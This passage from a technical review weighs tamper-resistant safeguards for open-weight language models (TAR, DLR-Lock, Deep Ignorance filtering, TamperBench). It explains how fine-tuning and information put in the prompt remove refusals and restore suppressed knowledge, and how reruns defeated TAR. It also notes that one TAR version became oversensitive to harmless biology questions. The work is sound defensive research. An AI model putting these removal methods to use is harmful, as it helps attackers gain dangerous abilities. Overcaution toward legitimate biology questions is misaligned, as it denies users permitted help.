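The networks in the earlier theorem, which gradient descent leaves unchanged, would completely block training, but only of one kind. The methods in this section only multiply the resources needed for training, and the attacker can often reduce the multiplier.

Rosati and colleagues measured this for SpecDef, the stretching method from the previous section. They applied it to every layer of a model with 360 million weights, then restored fast training by making the model larger. With a stretching factor of 100,000, the attacker needed a model about 4 times as large. Raising the factor a hundredfold, to 10 million, meant the model had to be only about 10 times as large as the original. Memory use rose to 9.3 gigabytes, which fits on many gaming graphics cards.

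Their theorem covers methods that make training take more steps. It doesn't cover the extra time and memory that DLR-Lock adds to each step, but converting a model back removes those too.

Sakamoto and colleagues accept that no lock can stop an attacker who can afford to train a comparable model or to distill one from the locked model's answers. They define a successful lock on the assumption that the attacker's budget is far below the cost of either. A lock can at most make fine-tuning as expensive as the cheapest substitute, which may be another company's open model, free to download. For a user who mainly cares about exam questions, the unlocked Qwen3-1.7B is already nearly as good as the locked Qwen3-8B and much cheaper to fine-tune.

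## Training models to keep their safeguards: TAR and Deep Ignorance

DLR-Lock slows all fine-tuning. A developer who mainly fears misuse could instead leave the model open to fine-tuning but make a few dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, hard to restore. This would remove one of the main reasons for wanting a run-only release. The best-known attempt, TAR, trained a model against simulated attacks, but other researchers got past its protection within months. Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data has worked better, although users can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

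### How ordinary safeguards come off

Developers usually add safeguards late in training, by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. Some also use unlearning, further training meant to make the model forget dangerous knowledge. Neither seems to change the model's underlying abilities much. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model. If safety training changes the weights from W to W + Δ, and Δ is small, anyone who fine-tunes the model only has to learn a change close to −Δ to undo it. They don't need to know Δ, because gradient descent can find that change.

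Removing safeguards can take very little training. In a 2024 talk, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, one of TAR's developers, said that the safeguards on Meta's Llama 2 held up well against manipulative prompts. But a couple of steps of fine-tuning removed them, he thought within a week of the model's release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Users can also remove safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data often weakens them.

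The broadest test so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five had extra defences. For each model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing.

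An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, because careless fine-tuning can ruin a model. Without this rule, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful got only 18% of the exam questions right, down from 59%, so it would have been little use to an attacker.

Even with the rule, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Size didn't help in a smaller test, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version reached 0.83 under the same type of attack. The usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant didn't make a consistent difference either. After tampering, Qwen3 models with this training scored slightly lower than those without it, while Llama 3 models with it scored slightly higher, apparently because the Llama assistants gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

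### TAR: rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Like SOPHON in the previous section, TAR simulates fine-tuning and adjusts the model to make that fine-tuning less effective. It protected a language model with 8 billion weights, rather than the small image models used with SOPHON.

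The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this means training the model until text on the forbidden subject produces internal signals that resemble random noise. The developer then repeats the following loop, which Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 times for each subject:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the forbidden subject for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
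2. Test the copy on forbidden text, and calculate which change to its weights would make it do worse.
3. Calculate which change to the original model would best preserve its performance on ordinary text.
4. Apply a weighted mixture of both changes to the original model, and discard the copy.

In symbols, the loop searches for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

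Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L_TR is high if that model is still good at the forbidden subject, and E is the average over different simulated attacks. L_retain measures damage to ordinary performance, including how far the model's internal signals on harmless text have drifted. The two λs set the balance between resistance and ordinary performance. For biosecurity and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues gave resistance four times the weight.

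In the second step of the loop, TAR simplifies the calculation by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight influences all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible for a large model. In the first section's example, one step of fine-tuning moved the mail filter's top left weight from 1 to 0.8. TAR would calculate which way to push the weight from 0.8, then push the original weight of 1 in the same direction.

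The choice of L_TR mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, it learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Maximising entropy worked better. Entropy is highest when a model spreads its predictions evenly, such as by giving each of four possible answers a 25% probability, which is no better than guessing. With this measure, the model eventually resisted the simulated attacker at all 64 steps.

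### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They measured its knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not themselves hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%. The researchers attacked each protected model with 24 or 26 variants of fine-tuning, usually for 500 steps, and averaged the results. LLMU, in the table, is an earlier unlearning method that did best among the alternatives they tried.

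| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| LLMU, after attacks | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| Other subjects, unprotected | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR kept the model's scores close to chance after attacks that restored most of the knowledge LLMU had suppressed. But it also lowered scores on unrelated exam subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The biosecurity model's margin above chance in those subjects fell from about 42 points to 30, a drop of more than a quarter.

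TAR did much less for refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

In their first abstract, from August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR (2025), they reduced this to hundreds of steps. They also replaced the conclusion that tamper resistance is "a tractable problem" with the more modest one that progress on it is possible.

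### Independent tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's biosecurity model. They used the TAR team's own code and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Some of the reruns produced similar results, but the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the unprotected model's. An attacker whose first attempt failed would only have to try again a few times.

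Averaging had hidden another weakness. Of the 28 attacks in the first version of the TAR paper, 20 used the same approach on the same dataset with different settings. Both teams found that two of the 28 attacks largely removed the safeguard. Two results out of 28 barely affect an average, but a real attacker would use the method that works.

Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR stopped some attacks. The gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and they suspect that this changed the weights so much that the model broke. Fine-tuning that avoided this early instability consistently recovered most of the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem with their first choice of L_TR, where the defence affected only the start of the attack.

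In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the TAR model on text with no information about biological weapons, and this restored much of its score on the biosecurity questions. The text couldn't have taught the model the answers, so it must already have had the knowledge. Even without fine-tuning, an earlier version of the TAR model got over 45% of the questions right, instead of about 25%, when the researchers put them in a chat format and let the model answer freely.

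At the TAR team's request, Qi and colleagues tested a newer version, which no longer had this flaw. But it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions and did noticeably worse on a wider range of tasks. It also complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

Tamirisa and colleagues do not seem to have published a rebuttal. Qi and colleagues confirmed with TAR's developers that they had reproduced the method correctly. In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues thank several members of the other team and accept that TAR's resistance varies with the type of attack. They argue that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses, and report that training against a particular attack can close a particular gap. This is a reasonable answer to any one attack, but a published model can't be patched, so the developer has to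 guess which attacks will come before releasing it.

Qi and colleagues see some value in TAR because it makes some attacks harder. They compare such defences to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, a useful guarantee because it specifies both the attacker and the time. They want developers of AI safeguards to make similarly specific claims.

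### Other defences in 2026

Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about TAR, though their benchmark measures harmful answers and TAR's main claim was about knowledge. The published TAR model's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct's. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to answer in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers.

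They also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to under 10%, yet these models still scored 0.70 or more for harmfulness after an attack.

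Some defences helped against a much weaker attack. One of them, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07 with carefully chosen settings. A developer could therefore use these methods to prevent accidents or discourage half-hearted attempts, but not to stop someone willing to run an ordinary fine-tuning job.

Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, noticed that researchers often report that their own defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last several hundred steps when others test them.

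### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. They removed documents related to biological threats from the enormous collection of text used in pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a language model learns most of what it knows.

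Reading hundreds of millions of documents carefully would take too much computation, so they built a filter with two stages:

- A simple program searches each document for terms on a blocklist. Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
- A small language model then reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a set threshold are removed. The researchers had trained this model on about 198,000 labelled examples.

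The second stage keeps documents that only mention a pathogen, such as a news report about flu. Running this stage used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model. The whole filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One received unfiltered data. The strictest filtering used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.4% of those in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version applied both steps of the filter in the final stage and removed about half as much there.

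The filtered models knew much less about the forbidden subject, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because it required a lot of computation, was delicate, and had already been found inadequate in earlier tests.

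Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps probably cost around $200. Its author knows of no rigorous study of how this cost changes with model size. Each step costs more for a larger model, but nobody knows whether restoring an ability would take more steps or fewer.

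### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

TAR leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights and tries to stop fine-tuning from restoring access to it. An attacker who gets past this defense recovers all of the knowledge at once, which is why training on unrelated text was enough. A filtered model has little dangerous knowledge to recover, so training on unrelated text should restore very little. The attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it, and the effort required depends on how much the model has to learn.

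TAR can protect a finished model, but filtering has to come before pretraining. A developer who later discovers another dangerous subject, or a mistake in the filter, may therefore have to retrain the model from scratch. However, TAR damaged unrelated abilities in every test, while filtering seems not to have damaged them.

Filtering still has drawbacks for some honest users. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and Casper and colleagues note that the filter also removed many harmless documents. A vaccine researcher would probably find a filtered model less helpful and would have to teach it some of the same biology that an attacker wants.

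The evidence for filtering is also less independent than the evidence against TAR, because Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering. The 6.9-billion-weight models in Deep Ignorance were weaker than the best open models of their size. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version got half of the WMDP biology questions right, and tested them on single questions, not as chatbots or agents.

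### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use the missing information if a user puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool that finds it. Tse and colleagues point out that unlearning has the same limit, even when it actually removes the knowledge. Filtering therefore probably helps most where the information is hard to find, or where using it takes background knowledge that doesn't fit in a few documents.

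O'Brien and colleagues partly closed this gap with circuit breaking, which trains small add-ons to scramble the model's internal signals when it processes harmful text, including text in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than either alone. But circuit breaking is itself added after pretraining, and attacks that combined fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt defeated every defence in the study.

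Users of a run-only release could also put anything in the prompt, but they could not fine-tune away the refusals or the circuit breaking. Filtering and a working lock would therefore each cover part of what the other misses.

### Which abilities can a developer filter out?

Filtering may work unusually well for biological threats. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can produce durable safeguards when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It works less well for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests, and for narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering suits computer hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

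OpenAI researchers found that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation the filtering took, so outsiders can't easily diagnose failures.

Larger models may need stricter filters, since they can learn more from each document the filters miss. They may also work out dangerous facts by combining harmless ones. A developer could instead train a model to keep selected abilities in separate modules, then withhold those modules at release. Tse and colleagues describe recent work on this approach, which researchers have so far shown only at small scale.

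### What experts and developers recommend

Tse and colleagues summarise the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as describing tamper-resistant training as promising but so far hard to achieve robustly. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, developers can at best make harmful fine-tuning take more effort than it is worth.

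Most developers of leading open models do not publish tests of how hard their safeguards are to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss is the only such model whose developer is known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) likewise found no public evidence that leading developers rigorously test their open models with the safeguards removed. Their research also suggests that the gap in dangerous capabilities between models with and without safeguards grows with model size.

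Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, not by how it behaves at release. Most users couldn't remove a strong safeguard themselves, but one professional team could remove it and publish the modified model for everyone else to download.

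The framework calls filtered training data one of the most durable defences available, but advises against relying on it alone. It recommends restricted or gradual release for models whose risks are tolerable only with further precautions. Z.AI followed a version of this approach with its GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access and offered it through an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

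Tse and colleagues also consider encrypting a model's weights and managing the keys on the GPU, so that nobody could run or modify the model without authorisation. They call these approaches "conceptually promising" but say that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of leading models. That is true of running a large model under encryption or obfuscation, but less so of secure hardware, which Google already uses to offer Gemini on customers' own servers. Such hardware does not reliably withstand a physical attack by the server's owner, however.
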